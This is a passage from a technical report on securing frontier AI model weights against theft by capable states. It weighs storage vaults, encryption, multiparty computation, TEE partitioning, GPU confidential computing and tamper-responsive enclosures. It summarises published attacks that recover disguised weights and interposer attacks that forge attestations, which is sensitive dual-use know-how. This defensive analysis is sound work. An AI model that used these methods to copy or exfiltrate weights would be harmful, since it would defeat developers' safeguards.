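Copies used for inference are probably the most attractive to thieves of any in the halls. They are finished, stay the same for weeks, and after compression fit in much less hardware than a copy in training. A developer that serves many customers also needs many of them. If it sells access to its covered model from every building, every building holds complete copies.

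Fine-tuning repeats the full training cycle, so its accelerators hold weights, gradients and often optimizer state. It usually takes much less data than pre-training. SK Telecom used about 8.2 trillion tokens for pre-training and about 0.3 trillion for everything afterward, including reinforcement learning. Token counts understate the compute needed for reinforcement learning, which also has to generate its samples. Still, a developer could plausibly fit fine-tuning into an enclave much too small for pre-training.

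Evaluation, which means running the model on tests, creates copies of the weights in places that are easy to overlook. Researchers test checkpoints during a training run as well as the finished model. The Kimi Team took an early checkpoint of Kimi K2, trained it further in three ways and compared how well the resulting models answered factual questions. Each such experiment loads another copy on machines outside the main run. In 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to restrict them to data centers. The developer has to stop keeping weights on researchers' machines before either design can work.

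### Writing checkpoints and restarting

During training, the halls and the checkpoint store exchange terabytes at high speed. For Llama 3, each GPU saved its own part of the checkpoint, between 1 MB and 4 GB, to a storage system of 7,500 servers. The system held 240 petabytes and could sustain writes of 2 TB per second, with a peak of 7 TB per second. At 14 bytes per weight, a full checkpoint would be about 5.7 TB, which the system could store in around three seconds. Meta wanted fast writes because GPUs wait during them, and frequent writes because a failure erases all work since the last checkpoint.

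A store like this needs fast connections to every hall in the run and must send everything back whenever a failure forces a restart, so it cannot be an isolated room with only a handful of visitors. It is more practical to keep working checkpoints in an encrypted store near the accelerators and move only the important ones, such as the final weights, to a storage vault.

Encryption protects stored checkpoints, but not the weights when machines reload them after a restart. Machines can encrypt a checkpoint with a key that can't decrypt it, but to reload it they need either the decryption key or the readable weights. At a big site, restarts may happen daily. A vault can control when it releases keys and to which machines, and it can log each release, but it can't control the readable copy in the data halls afterward.

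The checkpoint store is also the most convenient place to steal from, because it holds complete copies of the weights that survive a power cut. A thief does not need to rebuild the developer's cluster to use them, because NVIDIA's training software can load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of accelerators from the one that saved it.

### When a checkpoint becomes worth stealing

At the start of a training run the weights are random numbers, and a checkpoint from the first day is useful only for what it reveals about the model's design. Later checkpoints take steadily more computation to produce, but their usefulness grows less evenly, partly because developers save their best data for the end of the run.

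SK Telecom deliberately saved its harder, more strictly selected data for the second stage of pre-training. The first stage used about 3.7 trillion tokens of English web text, selected for educational value. The second used only 0.2 trillion tokens, and later SK Telecom mixed in examples of instructions and answers. A thief who took a checkpoint between the two stages would get the benefit of most of the computing spent on web text, but would still need good data to finish the training.

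A model has most of its value by the end of pre-training. A thief who takes the weights then can do the remaining training for its own purposes, and has no safety training to remove because the developer has not added any yet. The remaining training takes some skill. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says that when the developers applied reinforcement learning for mathematics to a late checkpoint of their smallest model, the variety of its answers collapsed, and they had to alternate between mathematics and programming tasks instead. A capable state could hire people who can solve such problems.

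A reasonable test is whether the checkpoint is better than the models the thief already has, including those anyone can download. A frontier developer's checkpoint may pass this test well before the training run ends, since even an unfinished model could be better than the best open one. The draft SL5 standard would apply once a model passes the developer's own capability threshold. To use that rule during a run, the developer would have to test checkpoints often and predict when the model will cross the threshold, because protection that starts afterward leaves earlier copies exposed.

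Flexible checkpoints could in principle let a developer start a run in ordinary halls and move it into a compute enclave before the checkpoints become valuable. The savings would be limited because the enclave would still need enough accelerators to finish the run in a reasonable time. An attacker could also tamper with the model during the unprotected phase, and the developer would carry the damage into the enclave. Training inside the perimeter from the first step is safer for a model that will clearly need SL5 protection.

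### Work that needs no protected weights

Before a large run, developers test their ideas on small models. Meta's experiments to choose the size of Llama 3 used at most about 1/4,000 of the computation of the final run. The Kimi Team trained a model with 53 billion weights and found a possible source of instability in an existing optimizer, which it then modified for Kimi K2. SK Telecom tested a change to its architecture on a model with 20 billion weights. These experiments may reveal valuable training methods, but the accelerators that run them never hold the covered model.

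Data preparation can also happen elsewhere. SK Telecom had about 16 trillion candidate tokens and used a small classifier to score documents for quality and difficulty. It generated some of its synthetic training text with other organizations' open models and some with its own. But if a covered model writes such text, grades documents, or labels examples for a smaller model, that work is inference and belongs with the protected weights.

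Older and less capable models can run outside the enclave too. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a covered model could write high-level plans for experiments, and less capable models would carry them out in the wider protected network. Much of an automated research program would then run away from the weights, with very little data crossing the enclave boundary.

Operators like to move accelerators between jobs, which makes the weights harder to trace. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, training and evaluation shared a pool of accelerators, and software decided which came first. If a covered model may run on any accelerator in such a pool at some point in the year, the whole pool needs protection. A developer that wants a smaller enclave has to reserve accelerators for covered work and accept that some will occasionally stand idle.

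For each kind of work, the answer is close to all or nothing:

| Workload | Share of its accelerators holding readable protected weights | What is on the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a covered model | All | Part of the weights, plus gradients and usually optimizer state |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | All | The same; some may be in host memory |
| Reinforcement learning: samples | All | A complete copy in each replica |
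| Reinforcement learning: running commands and tests | None | Text and code from the model |
| Inference, including artificial training data | All | A complete, often compressed, copy in each replica |
| Fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings | All | A complete copy; fine-tuning adds gradients and optimizer state |
| Evaluation | All that run the covered model | A complete copy of a checkpoint or finished model |
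| Storing checkpoints | No accelerators involved | Complete copies on storage servers, preferably encrypted |
| Data filtering with small models | None | Training data and the small models' weights |
| Small experiments | None | Small models, and code that may reveal training methods |
| Running other models | None | Weights that need less protection |

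## Testing whether accelerators can compute without readable weights

A storage vault would be enough if the accelerators outside it could train and run a model without holding usable weights. Researchers have tried computing on encrypted numbers, splitting every number between separate machines, and disguising the weights so that only a small trusted device can decode the results. None of these methods can currently replace readable weights for a frontier model. Computing on encrypted numbers slows even a small language model by a factor of at least 10,000. Models with disguised weights run much faster, but attackers have broken many of the designs that are fast enough to use.

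### Why hiding the weights inside a chip is not enough

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers x, called activations, by a layer's table of weights W to get an output y:

y = Wx

If x is a 1 followed by zeros, y is the first column of W. More generally, someone who collects enough independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, can calculate W = YX⁻¹.

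Many of the tables in Llama 3 405B take inputs of 16,384 numbers, so 16,384 independent inputs would be enough in principle to calculate one. Rounding errors and similarities between inputs raise the number in practice, but one step of that model's training supplied about 16 million tokens. The calculation requires the values going into and coming out of a multiplication, which an intruder who can read an accelerator's memory can get but a customer who sees only prompts and answers can't.

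A vault-based design therefore has to disguise the weights and stop an intruder from matching readable inputs with readable outputs. Removing the disguise must also take much less work than the multiplication itself, or the vault might as well do the whole computation.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A data owner encrypts the data with a secret key and sends it to a server. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them and returns an encrypted result. The owner decrypts this result and gets the same answer, or nearly the same, as if the server had worked on the original numbers.

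Recent work on language models mostly uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted block. CKKS can add, multiply and shift the numbers in a block, but it cannot directly calculate square roots or exponentials, so developers approximate these with polynomials. A block also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications. A slow operation called bootstrapping allows more multiplications, and a model with many layers must use it repeatedly.

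*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running an encrypted 128-token prompt through a model with 8 billion weights in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for a prompt of the same length. These times cover processing the prompt but not generating an answer.

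Without encryption, the same GPU would probably take 5 to 10 milliseconds, since it can read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds. Even the faster system is therefore roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower than ordinary computing. At a slowdown of 10,000, Abilene's 400,000 GPUs would do the work of 40.

Another limitation is that these systems hide the customer's prompt from the server, not the weights. In Fan and colleagues' design, the server holds readable weights. To hide the weights as well, a developer would have to encrypt them. Nearly every layer would then multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers, which takes longer than multiplying encrypted numbers by readable ones.

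Encrypted weights would also take far more memory. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into a block of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. At the maximum size, each number takes almost 900 bytes, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary weight. One copy of a trillion-weight model could grow from 2 TB to nearly 900 TB and fill the memory of about 66 GB200 racks. Smaller blocks are possible, but they allow fewer multiplications before bootstrapping.

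### Multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation splits each secret number between servers. To hide a weight w, the developer picks a random number r, then gives r to one server and w − r to the other. Either share alone looks random, but together they add up to w.

The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplication is harder. If the shares of a weight are w₁ and w₂ and the shares of an activation are x₁ and x₂, the product is

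(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁

The first server can calculate w₁x₁ and the second w₂x₂. The other two terms mix shares from both servers, so the servers have to exchange masked numbers to calculate them. Non-linear steps, such as picking the larger of two numbers, need further exchanges.

Some systems reduce this communication by preparing secret keys in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026), which ran on two GPUs, one for each party, counts the time to generate these keys and their size as a separate overhead of every inference. Other systems combine the method with homomorphic encryption. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cut total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier combined systems. On BERT-Base, an old language model with about 110 million weights, it was 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast as homomorphic encryption alone.

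BERT-Base took 15 seconds to run under homomorphic encryption on one H100 in tests by You and colleagues. If the largest speedup Zhu and colleagues reported carried over to that setup, the run would still take about four seconds, compared with milliseconds normally. That would make it thousands of times slower, and BERT-Base is about 10,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different systems.

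Multiparty computation also depends on the servers not colluding. If both servers were in ordinary halls on one campus, an intruder who could reach one could probably reach the other and add their shares together to recover the weights. Moving one server into the vault would prevent this, but each share is as large as the original model and each server has to multiply by its whole share, so the vault would need about as much computing hardware as the halls.

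### What changes for training

All these timings are for inference, and training would be harder. The weights change after every step, so the system would have to update them while they remained encrypted or split. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Adam also divides by a square root, which CKKS has to approximate, and any errors carry over into the next step.

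The system would have to hide the gradients too. Someone who knew the starting weights and could read the averaged gradients at each step could repeat the optimizer's arithmetic and reproduce the finished model. Even a 10,000-fold slowdown would stretch a 100-day training run to about 2,700 years.

### Keeping a few layers in a trusted device

Partitioned execution keeps the secrets on a small trusted device and runs most of the arithmetic on an ordinary accelerator. The trusted device is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that other software cannot read. Researchers developed most of these designs for phones and customers' machines, where the owner might try to steal the model. On a campus, the vault could serve as the trusted device.

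Slalom, an early system described in *SpliTEE* (2026), hides only the activations. The trusted device adds a random mask r to the input and sends x + r to the accelerator, which returns W(x + r). The device then subtracts Wr, which it calculated in advance, to get Wx. This protects a user's data, but the accelerator still holds W.

Other designs keep part of the model inside the trusted device. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five of them in *No Privacy Left Outside*. Depending on the design, the device held the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1 percent of the weights, a random fifth of the layers, or only the non-linear steps. In the last design, the accelerator worked with disguised weights.

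To simulate theft, the researchers copied whatever the accelerator exposed into a public model and trained the result on the victim's answers to a small number of queries. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone. With the whole model exposed, they were 4.24 times as accurate, so shielding removed only about 10 to 15 percent of the advantage a thief gains from seeing the weights. Zhang and colleagues concluded that training can spread private information through the whole model, which makes it hard to identify a small part that contains it.

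Their own design, TEESlice, starts from a public model and trains small private additions that stay inside the trusted device. It matched the security of shielding the entire model and ran about a tenth as much computation in the device as the other designs. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shields similar additions called adapters. They found that keeping every adapter in the device caused too much communication delay, so they shield only those that would help a thief most. Both designs protect changes to a base model that the attacker may already have, but a frontier developer needs to protect the base model itself.

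### Disguising the weights

A trusted device could also give the accelerator a disguised table W + R, where R is a secret table of random numbers. The accelerator would return (W + R)x, and the device would subtract Rx. This hides the weights well, but Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that calculating Rx takes as much work as calculating Wx. Faster designs use disguises that are easier to undo, such as reordering the rows of the table, multiplying each row by a secret number, or adding a mask built from a few secret lists of numbers.

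These simple disguises leave patterns that an attacker can use. *Game of Arrows*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, treats each row of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. Reordering and scaling the rows changes their order and lengths but not their directions. Fine-tuning a public model changes the directions only slightly, so an attacker can match each disguised row to the closest row in the public original, then correct the lengths by training on a small amount of data.

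Against five published disguises, this attack matched at least 99.98 percent of the rows in the models with reported matching rates. The largest model attacked was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights. Copies of it scored about 95 percent on a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the same as with no disguise, while a copy made from queries alone scored 67 percent.

Wang and colleagues then proposed a defense called ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each row by adding a different multiple of one secret vector. Against this defense, their attack did only 10 percent better than queries alone. On a desktop computer with an old GPU, ArrowCloak ran 2.8 times as fast as shielding the whole model. The GPU's arithmetic took only 16 percent of the running time, and removing the disguise on the trusted device took 41 percent.

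Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak within about a year, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Every row contains some multiple of the same secret arrow, so they could find and remove the arrow using singular value decomposition, a standard method. They matched at least 99.92 percent of the rows without sending the victim any queries, and their copies of three classification models gave the same answers as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs.

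Adding more secret arrows weakened the attack. With 64 arrows, a copy of BERT-Base agreed with the original 95.5 percent of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48 percent, no better than guessing on a test with two possible answers. But each row in BERT-Base's square tables has 768 numbers, so undoing a 512-arrow disguise takes about 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 768 × 768 = 590,000 for the original calculation. For those tables, the defense became effective only after it required more multiplications than doing the original calculation inside the trusted device.

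Another defense, *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025), had a similar history. It disguised the weights with masks built from a few secret lists, and the paper reported that stolen copies were no better than copies made by querying the model. The disguise increased running time by about half, while shielding the whole model made it 112 times as long. Zhou and colleagues later used one general attack to extract accurate copies of models protected by LoRO, ArrowCloak and one of the older disguises. They also proposed new disguises that defeated this attack on models of up to 1.5 billion weights. They did not test the new disguises against an attack designed for them, and they do not claim general security.

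### Models without a public original

The attacks on row directions work only if the victim model was derived from a public one, and frontier developers usually train their models from scratch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simpler disguises may work in that case. But an earlier stolen checkpoint could take the place of the public model, and another kind of attack needs no related model.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies designs that hide the order of the weights and mask the activations. A secure version needs a new random mask every time, and the trusted device must calculate how each mask affects the result. For Llama 3 8B, new masks delayed the first token by 187 seconds. Mixing ten stored masks in random proportions reduced the delay to 3.6 seconds, so designers have a strong reason to reuse masks.

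Reuse makes the masks predictable. An attacker first sends the trusted device all-zero inputs, so that it returns only masks. From a little over ten of these, the attacker can work out every possible mixture and filter it out. The attacker then sends inputs with a single 1 in each position in turn, which reveals how the device reorders the numbers.

With this method, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6 minutes and one layer of the 405B model in about 101 minutes. At that rate, recovering all 126 layers of the larger model would take about nine days, and an attacker could shorten this by using more processors. The stolen copy of the 8B model was as accurate as the original and produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

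The attacker must control what enters the trusted device, which is easy on a phone but harder on a guarded campus. But the accelerators in the halls would send results back to the vault, so an intruder who controlled one could choose some of the vault's inputs. Some designs use hidden test calculations to detect false results, but Saini and colleagues also bypassed these checks by exploiting the same reuse of stored secrets.

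Wang, Guan and colleagues, who propose another defense in *SLIM*, also say that existing schemes with security guarantees are slow because they communicate with the trusted device so often, and that the efficient schemes are insecure.

### Traffic between the vault and the halls

Communication would be a much bigger problem on a campus than on a phone. Suppose a model has 100 layers and its activations are lists of 16,384 numbers at 2 bytes each. If the vault sends one list to the halls and receives one back for every layer, each token requires

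16,384 × 2 bytes × 100 layers × 2 directions ≈ 6.5 MB

At a hypothetical ten million tokens per second, the traffic would be about 65 TB per second, more than 30 times what Llama 3's checkpoint store could sustain. The vault would need about 650 network links of 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, all running at full capacity.

Assuming one exchange per layer is also optimistic, because each layer multiplies by several tables, with non-linear steps between them. A vault that handled the non-linear steps would also have to exchange the intermediate lists, some of which contain 53,248 numbers in Llama 3 405B.

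Training would produce similar traffic. Meta's run processed about 2.7 million tokens per second. At 6.5 MB per token, the forward pass would send about 17 TB per second, and the backward pass would add at least as much.

The vault would need considerable computing power to keep up. If it did even 1 percent of the work of Abilene's 400,000 GPUs, it would need 4,000 GPUs, or about 55 racks, and staff to repair them. An egress cap would also be useless with this much traffic, because at tens of terabytes per second a copy of the weights could leave in under a tenth of a second.

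### What remains possible

Homomorphic encryption is already usable for small models if the owner can wait. You et al. ran BERT-Base in about five seconds on eight H100s, which might be fast enough for occasionally classifying very sensitive text.

Keeping a few layers in the vault makes sense when they contain the only part worth protecting, such as small additions trained on secret data and attached to a model that anyone can download. It protects a frontier model much less. A thief with 95 of the model's 100 layers would still have to train replacements for the missing five, but that would probably take far less computing than training the whole model, and a capable state could do it.

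Disguising the weights could also delay an intruder who copied an accelerator's memory, because recovering the weights would take more work. But the disguise would slow the processing of every token, and the developer could not rely on it to stop a state with its own cryptographers. Accelerators still need readable weights for full-scale training and inference, so a vault is enough only if confidential computing can protect those weights inside the accelerators.

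## Testing whether accelerators can guard the weights themselves

Accelerators with confidential computing can hide weights from the host server's administrators and software, and in NVIDIA's own tests this slowed inference by only a few percent. If they could also withstand attackers with tools and physical access, a developer could keep its keys in a vault, leave the accelerators in ordinary data halls, and send keys only to machines that passed a security check. No commercial accelerator is secure enough for this if the attacker is a state. The weights are still readable in accelerator memory, and vendors do not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The protection also depends on server CPUs, and in 2025 researchers broke the defenses of leading server CPUs with less than $1,000 of equipment.

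### From a factory key to readable weights

Confidential computing begins with a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on and that nobody can change after manufacture. In NVIDIA's GPUs this includes a private key fused into the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, states that the GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware when it starts, and that the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. It adds that in confidential mode the GPU also disables its debugging port and closes the remote management paths that could reach a user's data.

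The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the server's CPU. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the host, which is the operating system and other software that control the server. The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on a secret session key and use it to encrypt the data they exchange.

The virtual machine still has no key to the weights. To get one, it must pass attestation, a check that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected code. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the sequence. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and GPU and sends them to a key broker, a service that controls the decryption keys. The broker has an attestation service compare the reports with known-good values. If they match, the broker sends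 the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

On a large campus, the key broker could run in the storage vault. The vault would then send out tiny keys instead of terabytes of weights, and could withhold keys from any server with altered firmware. *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying agreements about AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that NVIDIA supports attestation without an internet connection, which an isolated site would need. Attestation checks a machine's identity, settings and code, but it does not show whether someone has attached a probe to the circuit board.

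A model that spans several GPUs also needs protected links between them. In NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic for groups of up to eight GPUs.

### Where the weights remain readable

The best independent account of this system is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They note that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them. Irregular, an AI security company that has studied confidential inference with Anthropic, likewise describes the weights as unencrypted inside the trusted environment.

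The GPU divides its memory into a protected and an unprotected region. It guards the protected region with access control instead of encryption, using firewalls on the chip to stop the CPU and other GPUs from reading it. Speed is a likely reason, because an encryption engine would have to keep up with the memory. According to VentureBeat, each GPU in NVIDIA's new Rubin generation reads its memory at about 22 TB per second, six times the speed of its links to other GPUs.

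The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it. Newer CPUs and GPUs can skip this step by encrypting the connection between them.

| Location | State of the weights | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, before loading | Encrypted | The broker releases the key only after attestation |
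| The virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted in the memory modules, readable inside the CPU | The CPU's encryption and isolation |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted | Session key shared by the driver and GPU |
| Protected accelerator memory | Readable | Firewalls on the chip and the physical package |
| The accelerator's compute cores | Readable | The physical package |
| Links between GPUs in a server | Readable on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Encryption on Blackwell; none on Hopper |

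The physical package is an obstacle to attackers. Accelerator memory sits beside the processor under protective layers, and very dense wiring connects the two. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package and probing these connections technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They put such attacks outside their threat model, the list of attacks a system is meant to stop. But a state could buy the same GPU and practice on as many copies as it needed. At a site where GPUs fail every day, a failed attempt might also pass for an ordinary breakdown.

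### What the accelerator depends on

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues judged that commercial accelerators still fell short of SL5. One reason they gave was that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's trusted environment, so the GPU does not control them itself.

Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100 shows that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full privileges to configure it. Researchers have found many flaws in the technologies that AMD and Intel use to isolate these virtual machines, and the fixes require updates to the CPU's low-level code.

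The draft SL5 standard would instead make the accelerator an independent security domain. It would have to:

- keep its keys in a dedicated secure component that the host cannot read;
- cut off the host's access to memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt results before restoring that access;
- reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host;
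- check the signature on every piece of code before running it.

Even signed code can leak weights. An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small operations, such as multiplying matrices or copying data. A compromised host could order individually approved operations in a sequence that moves the weights somewhere it can read them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

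They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and does not need to trust the CPU. Its firmware also checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would be more work for the developer. It is unclear whether either method would work for training.

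Thiergart and colleagues also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA aims to stop, including interposers, small devices inserted into a connection to record or change its traffic. Only sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. The encryption should therefore protect against a technician who records traffic between the CPU and GPU with ordinary test equipment, but an SL5 attacker would have much better tools.

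Much of NVIDIA's design is also secret. Gu and colleagues had to work out what some security processors do from patents and intercepted communications, and they could test only one H100 at a time because their server did not support confidential computing across several GPUs. So a developer has to take much of the design on trust. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, for example to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory. They also advise developers to talk to chip makers while a chip is being designed, since new security features take years.

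### Rack-scale protection

Eight Blackwell GPUs can be enough for inference. Eight of the latest version have about 2.2 TB of memory, barely enough to hold a trillion weights at 16 bits each. Training needs many more GPUs. When Kimi K2 was trained, each copy of the model occupied 32 groups of eight GPUs, which constantly exchanged data.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper specifies an Intel or AMD CPU with confidential computing, but the GB200 racks planned for Abilene use NVIDIA's own Grace CPU. The protections it describes may therefore be unavailable at the best-documented gigawatt campus.

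NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, which began shipping in August 2026, are meant to remove the eight-GPU limit. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* claims a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them, at close to unencrypted speed. A rack this size could hold several copies of a trillion-weight model for inference without sending readable weights outside that domain. But these are a vendor's claims, and Gu and colleagues ran their independent tests on hardware two generations older. A larger domain also does not stop someone from probing the chips inside it.

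It also does not cover a large training run, which uses hundreds or thousands of racks. NVIDIA's reference design leaves network connections between applications outside its trust boundary, so the developer has to encrypt them separately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that encrypted links between accelerators could protect weights during training. The report draws on a 2024 workshop and presents this as a proposal that needs more research.

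### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion weights at 8 bits each, on a Blackwell Ultra server with an Intel CPU. NVIDIA ran the model with confidential computing on and off, for 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Length of each request | Loss of throughput per GPU | Average of seven tests |
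|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0 to 7.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0 to 3.6 percent | 2.8 percent |

Performance fell by an average of just under 4 percent across the 14 tests. It fell by 2 percent or less in only two of them, although NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance". On a campus with 400,000 GPUs, the average loss would equal the output of about 15,000 GPUs, which many developers would probably accept for their most sensitive model.

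Most of the performance loss comes from the extra time needed to send each piece of work to the GPU securely, so workloads made up of many small tasks slow down more than those with a few large ones. Workloads that move a lot of data between the CPU and GPU can also slow down, because encryption slows that connection. This could be a problem for training setups like Applied Compute's, which keep the optimizer state in the server's ordinary memory.

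Training can be far slower with confidential computing. In 2025, Lee and colleagues found that data-parallel training steps on four protected GPUs took 8 times as long on average as they did without protection, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. After every step, the GPUs combine their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring. Each GPU has to decrypt and check the data it receives, add its own numbers, and encrypt the result for the next GPU. This extra work grew with the number of GPUs.

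If the average slowdown applied to all of Abilene, 400,000 GPUs would do the work of 50,000. The slowdown should be much smaller on Blackwell and Rubin, which encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware. But NVIDIA's benchmark did not include training, and encrypting links in hardware within a rack does not speed up traffic between racks. A developer would need to measure a realistic training run across many racks before relying on confidential computing for pre-training.

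### Physical attacks on server memory

In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the trusted environments in Intel and AMD CPUs. All three used an interposer between the CPU and its memory modules.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Read and changed protected data on Intel; defeated attestation on AMD |
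| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys and forged attestations, including for NVIDIA's confidential computing |

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. The underlying weakness is also hard to fix in existing chips. To save time and space, these CPUs encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, which exposes patterns to an observer. NVIDIA avoids this on the CPU-GPU connection by varying the encryption for every message.

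NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper set a goal that interposers on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to encrypt that memory, and the attacks defeated their encryption within three months of the paper.

The same equipment would not work on accelerator memory. Server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so there is room to insert a board, but accelerator memory is inside the GPU's package and has no socket.

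A thief may not need to touch the accelerator, because an unprotected machine with a forged attestation could pass the key broker's checks and receive the key to the weights. The developer could restrict keys to machines in its own inventory, but an intruder who had tampered with one of those could still take the key or the weights from the CPU's memory. Vera Rubin uses NVIDIA's own CPU instead of the Intel and AMD CPUs that researchers attacked, but it may be vulnerable to a similar attack.

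An operation with a $1 billion budget can easily afford equipment costing $50 or $1,000. The attacker mainly needs time alone with a server, and technicians in an ordinary hall regularly take servers offline and open them. Guards, searches and a rule that nobody works alone therefore remain important even when every server in the hall uses confidential computing.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

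A developer could also seal the hardware. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's compute cores, memory and key store, but they don't specify a method.

Petrie and Aarne compare several kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it. That may be enough to verify a treaty, but the weights could be gone by the time of the inspection. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and immediately erases its keys and data. Its walls can contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, and a battery keeps them running if someone disconnects the power. Some designs would also destroy the chip, for example with a surge of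 voltage.

The devices that guard banks' cryptographic keys already work this way. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they could not estimate what that would cost per device.

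That uncertainty matters more for theft than for the uses they had in mind. A country that wanted to cheat on an AI treaty might have to tamper with thousands of accelerators, so even a moderate cost per device could deter it. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and might get it by opening a single server.

Accelerators are also much harder to seal than key devices. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to carry heat through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Sealing also makes maintenance difficult. At the rate that GPUs and their memory failed during 54 days of training Llama 3, a campus with 400,000 GPUs would have about 100 faults a day, and a sealed rack of 72 would have one about every eight weeks. If each fault permanently disabled a GPU, a rack would need six or seven spares to stay closed for a year. This estimate is pessimistic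 because many faults are less serious.

A larger enclosure is easier to build around existing equipment, but it contains more parts that can fail, and an intruder who gets through its single barrier can reach all of them. Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data center as the extreme case. At that scale, the sealed enclosure is a hardened building protected by guards instead of sensors.

### The secure weight module

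The most ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. RAND suggested such a device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it in more detail. At a workshop, 14 specialists from industry, government and civil society rated possible priorities for the field. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also reflects an idea's difficulty and how much work others are already doing on it.

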